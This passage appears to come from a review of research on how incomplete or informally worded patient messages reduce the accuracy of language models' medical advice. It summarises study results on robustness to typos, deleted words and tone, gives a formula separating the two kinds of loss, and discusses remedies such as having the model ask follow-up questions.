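In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant illness 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 91% to 99% when they were given the full scenario. Much of the drop in success therefore happened before participants made a decision. The rest happened because participants often left the right illness out of their answer even when the model had mentioned it. They had to choose from an average of 2.21 suggested illnesses per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right.

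The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information needed to identify the illness. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Correcting the spelling or tone of these messages would not have supplied the missing facts.

Wording may still have mattered in some cases. Two participants sent a model very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous type of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received advice to seek emergency care. Because a model's answers can vary even when the messages are identical, this pair alone does not show that wording caused the difference.

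Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, as Gourabathina and colleagues did in their conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant illness in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. How often they did so in a given scenario did not predict how often people would. Simulated conversations may therefore give a poor estimate of how altered wording affects real ones.

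### Separating style from missing information

A message from a real patient can lead to bad advice because of what it leaves out, how the patient writes it, or both. Let $A$ be the accuracy of a model's advice when a message contains either all the facts or only some of them, in either standard wording or the patient's own. The total loss is then

$$A_{\text{all, standard}}-A_{\text{some, own}}=\bigl(A_{\text{all, standard}}-A_{\text{some, standard}}\bigr)+\bigl(A_{\text{some, standard}}-A_{\text{some, own}}\bigr)$$

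The first bracket is the harm from missing information, and the second is the harm from style. To measure them separately, researchers would need to rewrite each patient's message in standard English without adding any facts, then compare the advice on all three versions. Bean and colleagues compared full scenarios with whole conversations, so their results combine both harms. Gourabathina and colleagues changed the style but intended to keep all the facts.

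Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of harm more directly in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, though not on advice to patients. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT (an older type of model for medical text) on detecting emotion in tweets, classifying medical abstracts and answering questions about doctors' notes. Software added typos, replaced words with similar-sounding ones ("deed" for "did"), or deleted words. The table counts the results in one set of comparisons. "Stable" means a loss of less than 5%, and "severe" means the score fell to less than half of the original.

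| Change | Improved or stable | Moderate loss | Severe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deleting words did the most damage, perhaps because a model can often work out a misspelled word but cannot recover a missing one. Some of the tests used far more typos and deletions than ordinary messages contain. Joshi and colleagues cite research that found typos in about 14% of health searches, but that is a share of searches, not of words.

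The effect of missing information may also depend on the model. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) describes GPT-4o as fairly stable when details were missing but easily misled by other people's opinions if the prompt stated them confidently. It describes Gemini 1.5 Flash as more dependent on a full medical history.

### Newer models and possible remedies

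Bean and colleagues published their study in February 2026 but collected the conversations between August and October 2024, and the models in both of Gourabathina's studies are similarly old. Today's models may react less to style. However, typos still lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in tests by Zhu and colleagues, so developers should check how their models respond to typos and style, preferably using real patients' messages.

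A spelling corrector could remove typos and extra spaces, but not the tone that had the largest effect in the main experiment. Rewriting every message in a neutral tone could also remove signs of fear or urgency that a doctor would want to see. Joshi and colleagues suggest giving a model several versions of a question and combining the answers. This should reduce random changes in advice, but would not help if the model's answers to every version were biased in the same direction.

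When patients leave out information, the most direct remedy is for the model to ask for it. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and argue that medical chatbots need the same skill. They recommend testing this skill with real users before release, because neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the failures in their study.
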